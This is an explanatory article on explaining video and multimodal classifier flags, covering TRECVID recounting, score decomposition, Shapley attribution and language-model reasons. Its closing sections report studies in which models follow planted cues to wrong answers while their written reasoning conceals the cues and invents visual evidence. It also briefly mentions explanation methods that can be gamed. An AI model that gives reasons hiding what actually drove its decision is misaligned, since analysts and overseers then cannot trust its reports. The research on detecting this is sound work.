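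NIST's *TRECVID 2013 Runs and Detailed Results* (2013) lists the text descriptions from PicSOM, a system from Aalto University in Finland, as not evaluated because they were all the same. In a note to their chart, Fiscus and colleagues give the repeated sentence as "visual content matches examples". That explanation may well have been faithful, since a system that only compares clips with examples can't give a more specific reason, but an analyst can't use this one.

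### Splitting a score into named concepts

To give more specific reasons, a system needs to know how much each named concept added to the score. It can calculate this exactly if the score has the form

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ*ᵢ* *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the output of the detector for concept *i*, *h*ᵢ is a function of that output alone, and *b* is a constant. The contribution of concept *i* is *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), and the contributions plus *b* add up to the score with nothing left over. The weighted sum in the truck search is the simplest case.

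A support vector machine, a standard classifier when NIST ran these evaluations, can also take this form. It scores a new clip by adding its similarity to positive training clips and subtracting its similarity to negative ones, with some training clips weighted more than others. If the similarity is a sum over concepts, the system can regroup the score by concept. One suitable measure takes the smaller of the two clips' outputs for each concept and adds these up.

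Suppose there are only two training clips, with equal weight, and *b* is zero.

| | Truck | Carrying |
|---|---|---|
| New clip | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Positive example | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Negative example | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The new clip's similarity to the positive example is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and its similarity to the negative one is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so its score is 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. The truck contributes 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 of this and carrying contributes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Carrying accounts for four fifths of the score, although the truck detector gave the higher output. The negative example also has a truck, so a truck does little to distinguish loading from anything else. A list of the strongest detector outputs would have put the truck first and misled the analyst about why the system flagged the clip.

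Many similarity measures multiply concepts together instead. The effect of each concept then depends on the others, so there is no single obvious way to divide the score among the concepts. Shapley values offer one rule for doing so.

An exact split of the score among detectors can still misdescribe the video. If the carrying detector responds to a man pushing a pram, it might contribute 0.4 to the score even though nobody in the clip is carrying anything. The analyst has to play the snippet to find that out, so the system also has to find the right snippet.

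### From a concept to a moment

A detector usually scores short segments of a clip, and the system combines these scores into one output per concept. How it combines them determines which moments it can show as evidence. Suppose the detector for carrying gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the six ten-second segments of a one-minute clip. If the system averages the scores, the output is 0.35, and the third and fourth segments supply 1.7 of the 2.1 total, or 81%. The analyst could watch those 20 seconds and see most of what the detector responded to. If the system takes the maximum instead, the output is 0.9 and comes from the third segment alone.

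When a classifier averages each concept's outputs across segments and scores the video with a weighted sum of those averages, the score can be divided by segment as well as by concept. Each segment's contribution is the weighted sum of its concept outputs, divided by the number of segments. The system can rank segments by contribution, show the top few, and name the concepts that contributed most to each.

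However, averaging discards the order of events. If the detectors work from still frames, a clip of a truck being loaded has the same average as the same clip played backwards, which shows an unloading. No choice of segments can then explain why the system labelled the clip as loading, because the system could not distinguish the two.

SRI International followed a similar sequence in 2013. Its system selected the relevant intervals in a flagged video, then the best concepts for each interval, along with spoken words and on-screen text. It kept a limited number of items of each kind and presented them chronologically. The BBN team dropped evidence with low confidence or little relevance to the event, merged items that overlapped in time, and ranked the rest by confidence and relevance, highest first. Chronological order makes it easier to follow what happened, while BBN's order suits an analyst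 who wants to stop reading once she has seen enough.

SRI also filtered items by matching them against keywords. This probably removes a lot of noise, but it can make a recounting more plausible than the decision behind it. If the flag came mostly from a patch of wall that appeared in many training clips, keyword matching would hide the wall and show the hammer.

Neural networks can locate evidence without using named concepts. The gradient method used for saliency maps also works on video if the software traces the event score back to every sampled frame. The sum of the values in a frame measures that frame's importance, and their pattern shows where in the frame the evidence is. The network only needs training labels for whole clips, which take much less work to produce than labels for every second. Like any saliency map, though, the result doesn't describe what it highlights.

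### The busking query

By 2014, NIST was asking for more than a list of observations. *Multimedia Event Recounting (MER)* (Sanders, Joy and Fiscus, 2014) defines a recounting as the system's query, filled in with scores and the evidence used to calculate them. Each system built its query from ten example videos, and judges could read it. This brought the explanation much closer to the actual calculation and made its gaps visible.

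The slides include a query for busking, or performing in the street for money. Its score is 0.66 times *D* plus 0.34 times *S*, where *D* is the output of a support vector machine for busking as a whole, and *S* combines eleven named objects, actions and scenes. The query doesn't specify what *D* responds to.

It also doesn't specify how to scale the sums. The example below divides each group's weighted sum by the total of its weights and then averages the three groups, which keeps *S* between 0 and 1. The weights come from the query, and the detector outputs are invented.

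| Group | Concept: weight × invented output | Group score | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | musical instrument: 1.000 × 0.9; street sign: 0.899 × 0.2; instrument: 0.484 × 0.8; dancer: 0.362 × 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.062 |
| Actions | dancing: 0.735 × 0.1; singing: 0.413 × 0.8; performing: 0.390 × 0.7 | 0.440 | 0.050 |
| Scenes | city street: 0.899 × 0.8; street: 0.899 × 0.9; parking lot: 0.574 × 0.1; sidewalk: 0.502 × 0.6 | 0.657 | 0.074 |

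For objects, the weighted sum is 1.503 and the weights total 2.745, which gives 0.548. The average of the three groups is also 0.548, so the eleven named concepts contribute 0.34 × 0.548 = 0.186. If *D* is 0.8, *D* contributes 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.528. The total is then 0.714, and the named concepts account for 26% of it.

With this scaling, named evidence can contribute at most 0.34, so it makes up less than half of any score above 0.68. At a threshold of 0.6, a clip with perfect named evidence needs a *D* of about 0.39, while a clip with no named evidence can pass with a *D* of 0.91. A recounting that listed the guitar, the singing and the street would be accurate but incomplete, because the analyst should also see that 74% of the score has no description.

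If the system added the weighted outputs without scaling them, *S* would be 4.07 and the named evidence would supply 72% of the total. An analyst therefore can't judge the importance of the named evidence from the figures 0.66 and 0.34 unless she knows that both parts use the same scale.

Scenes contribute more than objects in the example, even though a street without a musician isn't busking. This is partly because "city street" and "street" count much of the same evidence twice. The result also depends on the baseline used to measure contributions. Suppose the archive is mostly city footage, in which the street detector averages 0.7 and the musical instrument detector 0.1. Measured from zero, "street" contributes 0.032 and "musical instrument" 0.037, but measured from the archive's averages, they contribute 0.007 and 0.033. Both calculations are exact, but analysts usually want to know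 why the system flagged this clip and not the others, and the second comes closer to answering that.

### What the 2014 judges found

NIST selected 15 highly ranked videos for each of ten events and collected about five judgments of each recounting. Judges assessed only what a system had labelled key evidence, meaning the minimum needed to show that the video contained the event. They rated each description and its timing, then whether the evidence had convinced them that the event was there.

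For every team, the evidence was more convincing for videos that contained the event than for those that didn't. This is encouraging, because a recounting that was equally convincing for both would not help analysts discard false alarms. However, the judges rated how plausible the evidence was, not how faithfully it reflected the basis for the classifier's decision.

The systems' confidence in their evidence was less useful. Sanders and colleagues plotted confidence against the judges' ratings of the descriptions for three systems and found no consistent correlation, so an analyst who read the highest-confidence items first couldn't count on getting the best descriptions first.

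Some recountings were very short. The slides plot two systems whose key evidence took up 43% and 8% of total clip time, or about 26 and 5 seconds of a one-minute clip.

NIST ruled out comparisons between teams, so these results don't establish that the second system was five times as concise. Some teams didn't separate key evidence from the rest, and those that did disagreed about what was key. Teams also interpreted the task in three ways: some reported all the evidence their system had used, some reported only what they could put into words, and some chose the evidence that would do best in the evaluation. A team taking the last approach could get higher ratings than one that reported its system's reasoning in full, including the awkward parts, but the full account may be more useful to an archive buying a system.

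At least ten judges generally rated each query on whether it was concise and logical. The teams' queries varied widely in length, but the ratings suggested that judges paid little attention to length. Sanders guessed that they liked queries that named plausibly relevant things and actions. He would have marked many of the queries down for leaving out evidence they should have included, and NIST hadn't asked the judges about coverage. Analysts may well miss such omissions too, since it is easier to see that "musical instrument" belongs in a busking query than to notice that the query doesn't mention an audience or a hat full of coins.

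### Reasons from a probability model

A weighted sum treats each concept separately, but the steps in an activity are related. For example, people usually open a truck before they load it. In the DARPA programme, a team led by the University of Texas at Dallas tried to capture such relationships with tractable probabilistic logic models. "Tractable" means that a computer can calculate the necessary probabilities in a reasonable time. Gunning and Aha report that the team combined these models with neural networks and demonstrated the system on annotated cooking videos. Researchers later tested the Dallas tool with users.

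In general, a neural network proposes labels for what is in the video, and the probability model works out which activity best accounts for them. The explanation is built from these labels, and a much simplified truck example shows how they become reasons. Suppose 20% of clips from a loading bay show a truck being loaded, so the odds of a loading are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The network assigns the label "carrying a box" to 70% of loadings and 10% of other clips, so that label multiplies the odds by 7. It assigns "tailgate open" to 80% of loadings and 30% of other clips, so that label multiplies them by 2.67. A clip with both labels therefore has odds of 4.67, or an 82% probability of showing a loading.

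The multipliers show that the box was stronger evidence than the tailgate. Analysts can also use the same model to see why a video was not flagged. For example, if the network had reported the tailgate closed, the odds would have been 0.25 × 7 × (0.2 / 0.7) = 0.5, and the probability 33%. The analyst could then check the tailgate in the video.

This arithmetic assumes that the two labels are independent once the activity is known. Someone carrying a box towards a truck has probably opened the tailgate, so the example counts some evidence twice. Models like the Dallas team's can represent such dependencies and the order of events. These models' explanations are faithful to the probability model, but the analyst still needs a map or a snippet to check the neural network's labels.

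### Locating evidence in time today

Most of this work predates models that process video and language together. In 2014 a system's evidence could include only concepts it had detectors for. A model can now take a video and a sentence describing an event, such as "a man puts a box into a truck", and return the event's start and end times. Researchers call this task temporal grounding and usually score it by dividing the overlap between the returned and correct intervals by the total time the two cover. If the loading lasts from second 20 to second 40 and the model returns 25 to 50, the overlap is 15 seconds and the total is 30, for a score of 0.5.

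This removes much of the work of building detectors and lets analysts look for evidence that nobody anticipated. Long recordings are still difficult for models that sample frames sparsely. A model that scores 0.5 may also miss important evidence. In the example, the model left out the first five seconds of the loading, which might be the only ones that show the driver's face.

A more basic problem arises when the archive uses one model to flag clips and another to locate the evidence. The second model finds when someone loads a truck in the clip, whether or not that moment led the first model to flag it. If the classifier flagged a clip because of a logo at second 50, the second model may still find a real loading at second 25. That snippet would be a plausible explanation of the flag but not a faithful one.

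Removing the snippet and scoring the clip again is a useful check, as it is with regions of an image. In the six-segment example, cutting the third and fourth segments lowers the average carrying output from 0.35 to 0.1, so those 20 seconds raised the score. Cutting the first two segments instead raises the average to 0.475, because their outputs are below it. The software should therefore compare each cut with cuts of the same length elsewhere in the clip. If removing the cited seconds lowers the score no more than removing others does, the snippet doesn't explain the flag, though it may still show the event.

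## Explaining a flag that combines video, text and records

A camera films a truck at a loading bay, the gate log lists an entry at the same hour, and a radio transcript includes the words "nearly full". A system that uses all three can flag the clip even if the video alone would not justify it. The explanation then has to cover the video, the log and the transcript, and what they add in combination. How much of this a software tool can recover depends on the stage at which the system combines the data.

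### Combining scores or combining features

In late fusion, a separate classifier scores each source, and a simple rule such as a weighted sum combines the scores. In early fusion, the system joins the features from all the sources before one model processes them. In joint fusion, each source has its own network, these networks feed a shared one, and developers train them all together.

A weighted sum of source scores splits exactly into a contribution from each source, just as a weighted sum of video concepts splits into a contribution from each concept. But a system that only adds source scores cannot compare details across sources. Suppose the truck in the video has one number plate and the gate log lists another. The system scores the video and the log separately for signs of loading, then adds the results, so the total is the same whether or not the plates match. The explanation "the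 truck in the video matches the log" would be plausible but unfaithful. A model with early or joint fusion can respond to the match, but its score does not come in separate parts, so software has to work out the contributions by experiment.

Late fusion can multiply inputs instead of adding them. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) classifies CLIP as late fusion because it keeps image and text apart until the end. CLIP then multiplies the two embeddings, so neither has a score of its own. No part of the result comes from the picture alone, just as no part of a rectangle's area comes from its width alone.

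XFake, a news-checking system, is a working example of late fusion by weighted sum. Yang, Pentyala and colleagues (2019, *XFake*) built it with DARPA funding, and Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* lists Texas A&M, where most of them worked, among the explainable AI programme's teams. XFake estimates the probability that a political news item is fake, using only the text of a statement and attributes such as the speaker and the context. One part scores the attributes with 80 decision trees trained to imitate a neural network. Another scores the statement's words with a neural network, and a third scores eight features of its style, such as the proportion of adjectives. XFake adds the three scores with weights of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28.

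For one item with a score of 0.76, XFake ranked the statement as the most important attribute, highlighted words including "invited" and "Russia", and listed the proportions of proper nouns, adjectives and nouns as signs of fakery. It also retrieved similar items from its training data. A user who finds the noun proportion unconvincing can disregard it and still use the other evidence.

Yang and colleagues weighted each part in proportion to its accuracy, which was 67.1% for attributes, 67.3% for words and 53.2% for style. They describe the data as evenly distributed, so a guess would be right about half the time. The style part gets 28% of the weight, although it is barely more accurate than guessing. It would get about 9% if the weights were based on improvement over 50%.

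### Dividing a score among the sources

When a score has no separate parts, researchers often divide it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the sources and the payout is the clip's score. The software scores the clip with every combination of sources. Suppose a truck-loading clip has video V, gate log L and radio transcript T, with these results:

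| Sources used | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| V | 0.40 |
| L | 0.20 |
| T | 0.10 |
| V and L | 0.70 |
| V and T | 0.50 |
| L and T | 0.30 |
| V, L and T | 0.85 |

The video adds 0.40 if it comes first. If it comes last, it adds 0.55, because the log and transcript reach only 0.30 without it. The video's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order.

| Order | V adds | L adds | T adds |
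|---|---|---|---|
| V, L, T | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| V, T, L | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| L, V, T | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| L, T, V | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| T, V, L | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| T, L, V | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.117 |

The general formula, as *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives it, is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ*S* [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

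where *n* is the number of sources, *v* is the score, and the sum covers every set *S* of sources that leaves out *j*. The shares always add up to the full score (less the score with no sources, which is zero here). A source that never changes the score gets nothing, and two sources that always add the same amount get equal shares.

Three sources need only eight scores, one for each combination. The number doubles with each extra input, so for hundreds of image patches and words the software has to score a sample of the combinations.

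Many researchers set *v* to the system's accuracy over a whole test set, which shows which sources help it to be right in general. An analyst asking about one flag needs *v* to be that clip's score. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that accuracy is a bad guide to what a model used, because a model can rely heavily on the picture and still be wrong. Removing the picture then does not lower accuracy, so the picture seems not to matter.

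### What the shares hide

As percentages, the shares are 55% for the video, 31% for the log and 14% for the transcript. At a threshold of 0.6, the flag needs both the video and the log, and would survive without the transcript. The video scores 0.40 alone and 0.50 with the transcript, and crosses the threshold only when the log is added. An analyst who saw only the shares might conclude that the video was mainly responsible for the flag and would have been nearly enough by itself. The table of eight scores shows which combinations cross the threshold, and it is short enough to give to the analyst.

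The video and the log score 0.40 and 0.20 separately but 0.70 together, which is 0.10 more than their sum. With the transcript present, the same calculation gives 0.85 − 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.15. *Lluna* (2026) measures a pair's interaction by averaging the values with and without the third source, which gives 0.125 for the video and the log. The other two pairs have interactions of 0.025 each.

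Shapley shares divide these amounts among the members of each pair, so part of the video's 0.467 comes from the fit between the video and the log. InterSHAP, a measure described in *MSCR* (2026), subtracts a source's interactions from its Shapley value to get the source's own effect, then reports the proportion of the output that comes from interactions. In the example, the sources' own effects are 0.392, 0.192 and 0.092, and interactions supply the other 0.175, or 21% of the score.

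Adding more types of data can improve a system even when the types don't interact. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) discusses a brain tumour study that combined tissue images with gene data and credited the improvement to synergy without measuring that synergy. The paper's title reports evidence for "additive signal integration". A vendor's claim that its system "connects" video and records should likewise be backed by a measurement of how they interact.

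### Methods that separate sources from interactions

MM-SHAP calculates a Shapley value for each word and image patch, then adds up the absolute values to find each source's share of the total. Parcalabescu and Frank found that this share depends on the input as well as the model. For LXMERT, an early-fusion model, text accounted for 35.5% on average when captions matched their pictures and 62.8% when they didn't. An average for the whole system is therefore a poor explanation of a single flag. Using absolute values also hides disagreement within a source. If one line of a log adds 0.15 and another subtracts 0.15, the log's contribution counts as 0.30, although its net effect is zero.

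*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) isolates the interaction between sources by re-pairing inputs. Suppose a video scores 0.70 with its own log and averages 0.45 with other videos' logs. Its log averages 0.30 with other videos, and random pairs average 0.15. The two sources separately account for 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.60, so the interaction is 0.10. DIME then uses LIME to show which details produced each part. When a model answered "glass" to a question about what a table was made of, the image's separate contribution came from a bottle and a wine glass as well as the table, while the interaction with the question came only from the table.

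Five annotators judged whether single sources or interactions between them had dominated 52 predictions, always using ordinary LIME first and then DIME. With DIME, their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5, and their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57 (where 1 is perfect). However, the fixed order may explain some of the gain, and annotators can agree and still be wrong. A test on artificial data with known answers gives better evidence that DIME separates these effects correctly. DIME's explanations had correlations of at least 0.94 with the true effects, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LIME. Adding sources greatly increases the computation DIME needs; with 100 samples, two sources require 10,000 runs of the model and three require a million.

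*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using gradients. It measures how much a small change in one word alters the effect of a small change in each part of the image. If the score is just a sum of separate contributions from the text and the image, this measure is zero everywhere. The researchers also asked people to predict a question-answering model's output from its explanations. People were right 55% of the time when they saw only single-source effects, 65% when they also saw interactions, and 82% with the full set of displays, but each figure comes from just three people.

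Later methods are more detailed. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates the interaction between every image patch and every word, which takes about 70 seconds per item on a laptop at its usual setting. A strong positive interaction can still lead to a wrong answer. One model, asked the colour of a bottle's top, answered "orange" instead of "white" because the question interacted with colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) extends MM-SHAP to systems that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements, which could show whether a doubtful word in a transcript came from the audio or the video.

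Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, report separate figures for image, text and the interaction between them, along with an edited version of the item that changes the decision. They tested several methods on classifiers trained to depend on one source. MM-SHAP identified the right source for 97% of inputs when it was the text but only 28% when it was the image. InterSHAP and their own method were right every time. The tests were simple ones with coloured digits, and the researchers were comparing their own method with others, but the results are a reason not to trust an MM-SHAP percentage by itself.

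Their method also looks for flags that depend on the sources unusually. In a test with chest X-rays and written reports, they trained a classifier on images in which a hospital's mark indicated disease. The image's average share was 19% without the mark and 78% when the mark had misled the classifier. A sudden change like that could alert analysts to a new logo or caption in an archive's footage, though a false clue that appears in most items would look normal. At 45 to 71 seconds per item, checking all 1,158 flags in the hypothetical truck search would take 14 to 23 hours.

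### Scoring a clip without one of its sources

Shapley values require a score for the clip without its log, but a model built to take a log needs some input in its place. Parcalabescu and Frank replace image patches with black and words with a mask symbol. A black video paired with a normal gate log, like a partly erased image, may be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the shares unreliable. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues for using only inputs that could plausibly occur, partly because someone could otherwise build a model that is biased on real data but looks harmless on the artificial inputs used to explain it.

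Substitutes that look more natural also have problems. An average log might list 0.4 of a truck, which a real log would not. A log borrowed from another clip is realistic by itself but may not fit the video, for example if the video shows a truck at the gate and the log covers a day when the gate was shut. Hasić and colleagues generate realistic edits, but they too score the edited image with the original text without assuming that the two are compatible.

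The choice of what replaces a missing source can change the explanation a great deal. In the example, the video scores 0.40 without the log and 0.70 with it, so the log adds 0.30. If the software instead replaces the missing log with a row of zeros, and the model treats zeros as a gate with no traffic, the video's score might fall to 0.25, and the log would seem to add 0.45. An explanation should therefore state what replaced the missing source.

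### Copied, missing and contradictory records

Suppose a clerk types a dispatch sheet from the gate log. The system gives the video 0.35, the log 0.20 and the sheet 0.20, for a total of 0.75. Without the sheet the score would be 0.55, below the threshold of 0.6, so the item is flagged only because of a copy. The explanation shows two records that agree, which would justify confidence if they were independent. XFake has a similar weakness. Its three parts all use the same statement, so the important attribute, highlighted words and noun count can look like three separate reasons when they come from one sentence.

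Shapley shares don't reveal that one record is a copy of another. In this additive system, each record gets 0.20 and their interaction is zero. A system that recognised the repetition would give the pair 0.20 in total, an interaction of −0.20. Zero interaction between two records with the same content is therefore a sign that the system may have counted the same evidence twice. A negative interaction is ambiguous, since Wang and Wang note that it can mean either redundancy or conflict. The safest approach is to record where each document came from and treat all copies as one source, removing them together. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which studies models that predict brain activity, had to do this with video because its model received extra copies of the visual data, which would have restored the video after the researchers removed it.

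The system can also mistake missing records for negative evidence. If nobody digitised the gate log for March, it may treat the gap as a month without trucks and lower the score of every March clip. The explanation would then list the log as evidence against loading, perhaps at −0.15, with the reason "no matching entry". The analyst needs to know whether a search of the log found no entry or there was no log to search. The system needs a separate code for "not available" so that explanations can label the two cases differently. A missing source can also inflate the attribution given to the others. Hasić and colleagues note that when one of two sources is completely corrupted, their method gives the other 100% of the attribution by construction, even if its evidence is weak.

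Combining scores can hide contradictions between sources. With equal weights, a video score of 0.9 and a log score of 0.1 average 0.5, and so do two scores of 0.5. An analyst who sees only the average can't tell whether the sources conflict strongly or are both inconclusive. An explanation should show how much each source raised or lowered the combined score, so that a log that counted against the flag isn't listed as a reason for it.

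Opposite signs are only a modest warning of error, however. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), the error rate was 38.9% for the 357 clips in which text and video pushed the prediction in opposite directions and 32.4% for the other 371, a difference that could be chance. Models may also give more weight to one kind of evidence. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models on video, sound and text that contradicted one another. On its synthetic examples, text supplied 44% of VideoLLaMA2's accuracy, 55% of Phi-4's and 64% of Uni-MoE-2's, more than video or sound in each case. If an archive's model also relies most on text, a mistyped log could outweigh clear footage.

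One response is to keep competing interpretations instead of settling on a single score. DARPA (2017) announced a programme for this, Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA). Its manager, Boyan Onyshkevych, said that analysts often study each medium separately and arrive at one interpretation, discarding others for lack of evidence even when nothing contradicts them. Combining these results late in the process can then produce a false consensus. The announcement, which reports no results, describes AIDA's goal as software that would combine information from many media, generate several hypotheses about what had happened, and attach a confidence level to each hypothesis and each piece of information.

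If a clip shows a truck being loaded at an hour when the log lists no vehicles, such a system might keep two hypotheses: the guard failed to record the truck, or the camera's clock was wrong. Both fit the video and the log, so a higher or lower score would not help the analyst choose between them, but checking the clock against another camera might.

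## Written reasons generated by a language model

A table of eight scores is exact, but an analyst has to work out what it means for the clip she is reviewing. A language model can state the same evidence in a sentence, such as "Two people carry boxes to a truck from second 20, and the gate log lists an entry at the same hour."

Such a sentence is quick to read. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word reason takes ten seconds. Reading one for each of the 1,158 flagged clips in the hypothetical truck search would take a little over three hours, compared with 19 hours to view the clips. A sentence can also combine information from video, records and sound, and the analyst can ask follow-up questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which explanations most commonly used text and charts, and the text often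 had a control for showing more detail.

Language models learn to produce likely text, so they can write a plausible reason for a flag regardless of what caused it. A written reason also doesn't show how much of a score it leaves out, whereas a chart could at least show the undescribed 74% of the busking score as a blank bar.

How far an analyst can trust a written reason depends on how it is connected to the decision. A separate model may write a justification for the classifier's decision, a language model may re-rank search results and generate reasons for the new order, or a single model may produce both the decision and the explanation.

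### A separate model that justifies the decision

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system that wrote explanations for the output of a classifier of 200 bird species. Its trained sentence generator received the classifier's image features and predicted species. For a western grebe, the generator might mention the long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye.

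The training had two goals. One was to match sentences that people had written about the birds. The other was to make each sentence specific to its species, so the researchers rewarded a sentence *w* by

R(*w*) = p(*C* | *w*),

the probability that a second classifier, which read only the sentence, would name the correct species *C*. This discourages descriptions like "a large bird with a white neck", which would fit an albatross too.

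Neither goal concerns how the image classifier reached its decision. If the classifier had recognised the grebe by the water around it, the generator could still have written about the red eye. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this, distinguishing "introspection", which explains how a model determines its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because it might be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

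A justification can also be false. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that such generators may mention features that are typical of a species but absent from the picture. In an archive, a generator that had learned that loading usually involves boxes could mention boxes whenever it received the label "loading", even if the item showed none.

### A language model that re-ranks search results

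X-CoT, a text-to-video search system, connects the written reasons more closely to the decision because the language model that gives them also chooses between videos. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In *X-CoT*, Pulakurthi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which an embedding model first finds the 20 videos closest to the query. The language model then compares neighbouring videos in this list, picks the better match in each pair and gives a reason. If it picks the lower-ranked video, the two swap places. The system can make up to ten passes through the list, but it reuses earlier comparisons, so a search takes fewer than 40 calls to the language model on average.

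The system then gives each video a strength θ, chosen so that the probability of video *i* beating video *j* is

θ*ᵢ* / (θ*ᵢ* + θ*ⱼ*),

and ranks the videos by strength. Finally, the language model summarises all its reasons in one explanation.

These reasons have a clear foil because each one explains why one video matched better than another. For a query about a woman discussing her part in a protest in Brazil, the model chose one video because it "explicitly mentions" such a woman. The wording is odd because the language model is given captions and tags that another model generated from sampled frames, not the video itself. A detail missing from that text can't appear in a reason.

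The final order can also contradict a reason. Suppose the model prefers clip A to clip B, but B beats both C and D, and C and D both beat A. The fitted strengths put B above A, although the model gave a reason for preferring A. A summary of the reasons might still include that one. The reasons also don't cover the first step, in which the embedding model chose the 20 candidates and dropped everything else.

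In one failed search, the query asked for a stop sign, and the explanation said the chosen video contained "a sign (possibly a stop sign)". The researchers attributed the failure to the query, because the sign in the target video was not a stop sign. This is worrying for an analyst because the explanation may have repeated a detail from her own query as if it were evidence from the video.

Pulakurthi and colleagues checked the explanations by comparing their embeddings with those of the top-ranked videos. The average similarity was 0.350 for X-CoT's first choice and 0.273 for the embedding model's, which they took as evidence that the explanations were faithful. The explanations do describe the chosen video better than the rejected one, but a description written after the choice could also match the chosen video better.

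On one collection, re-ranking raised the share of searches that put the right video first from 36.5% to 42.1% when CLIP chose the candidates, and from 47.2% to 49.1% when a model trained on videos chose them.

### One model that decides and explains

A multimodal model can examine a clip's frames, decide whether to flag the clip and write the reason in a single output. The reason can affect the decision only if the model writes it first, because it is then part of the input when the model writes the decision. Even then, it may not be the cause. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that some hidden factor could produce both the reasoning and the answer.

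Asking for a reason might also make the decision worse. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each model saw one or five labelled photographs from each of two to four classes, then had to classify a new photograph. The photographs came from standard collections of flowers, pets, textures and general objects. Each model answered in five formats, the last of which was description logic, a formal language for definitions that a computer can check.

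| What the model had to write | Average accuracy, four models | Accuracy of Qwen3 VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Label and a plain explanation | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| Label and a short list of visible features | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Label, features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Label and description logic | 90.1% | 83.0% |

The researchers conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, and average accuracy fell at every step. But adding a plain explanation lowered it by only 0.2 points, less than the standard error for any one model, and LLaMA 4 Scout scored slightly higher with an explanation than without (90.3% against 88.5%). Most of the overall fall comes from Qwen's poor results with formal logic. Without Qwen, the average drops only from 93.3% to 92.5%. An archive therefore has little reason to expect that asking for ordinary written reasons will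 make its flags less accurate, though these tasks were easy, and no model made a mistake on the flower photographs in the first three formats.

The format also affected how often explanations contained invented details. Another language model scored them from 1 to 5, where 5 meant no invented details and 4 meant one. Plain explanations averaged 4.46 and feature lists 4.81, so an archive would do better to ask for a short list than a paragraph. An explanation could be wrong even when the answer was correct. In early trials, a model could name the correct flower but give the wrong number of petals.

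Labels were more often correct when the explanation named features that separate the chosen class from the alternatives, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 in formats other than formal logic. A reason that would fit almost any clip of a yard is therefore weak evidence that the flag is wrong. The scores don't measure faithfulness, because the judging model compared the text with the photograph and had no access to the classifier's workings.

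### Testing whether the text is faithful

One way to test whether a model's written reasons are faithful is to take questions it answers correctly, add a cue that points to a wrong answer, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the cue affected the decision, and a faithful reason should mention it.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) ran this test on images in *Beyond What They Say*. In one set, a model had to name the colour of a polygon, and the researchers added marks to the picture that indicated a wrong option but left the polygon unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked to reason before answering, followed the marks in 44 of 50 scenes that it had previously got right. In 40 of those 44, its reasoning described the wrong colour as if it were visible in the image and didn't mention the marks.

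The researchers then added a written hint endorsing the same wrong option. The model now followed the cues in 49 of the 50 scenes and mentioned neither cue in only 6. Its explanations had become more open about the cues, although its answers were worse. Even so, 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned the written hint but not the marks.

The results varied by model and by type of image. Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in only 8 of 48 polygon scenes. On photographs with recoloured objects, Qwen2.5-VL followed the marks in 19 of 68 cases and never mentioned them. The main tests used small open models, so larger ones may behave differently.

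Asking the model to disclose cues didn't reliably help either. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL to give its visual evidence first and acknowledge any cues, it no longer followed cues without mentioning them on 40 matched polygon scenes, but it still gave the wrong answer the cue pointed to in 39. On 65 photographs, the same instruction raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the test to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5. The models had to say which of two objects was closer to the camera, and the cues included a thicker box around one object and hints written in the question or on the image. The reasoning models mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which practically never did so, however much the cues affected their answers. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues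 less often than written ones. OpenAI supplied only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and an analyst who uses a commercial model may also be reading a summary.

Some of the unfaithful reasoning was easy to spot because it led towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the other one. One example described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Software could look for flags whose written reasons support the opposite decision.

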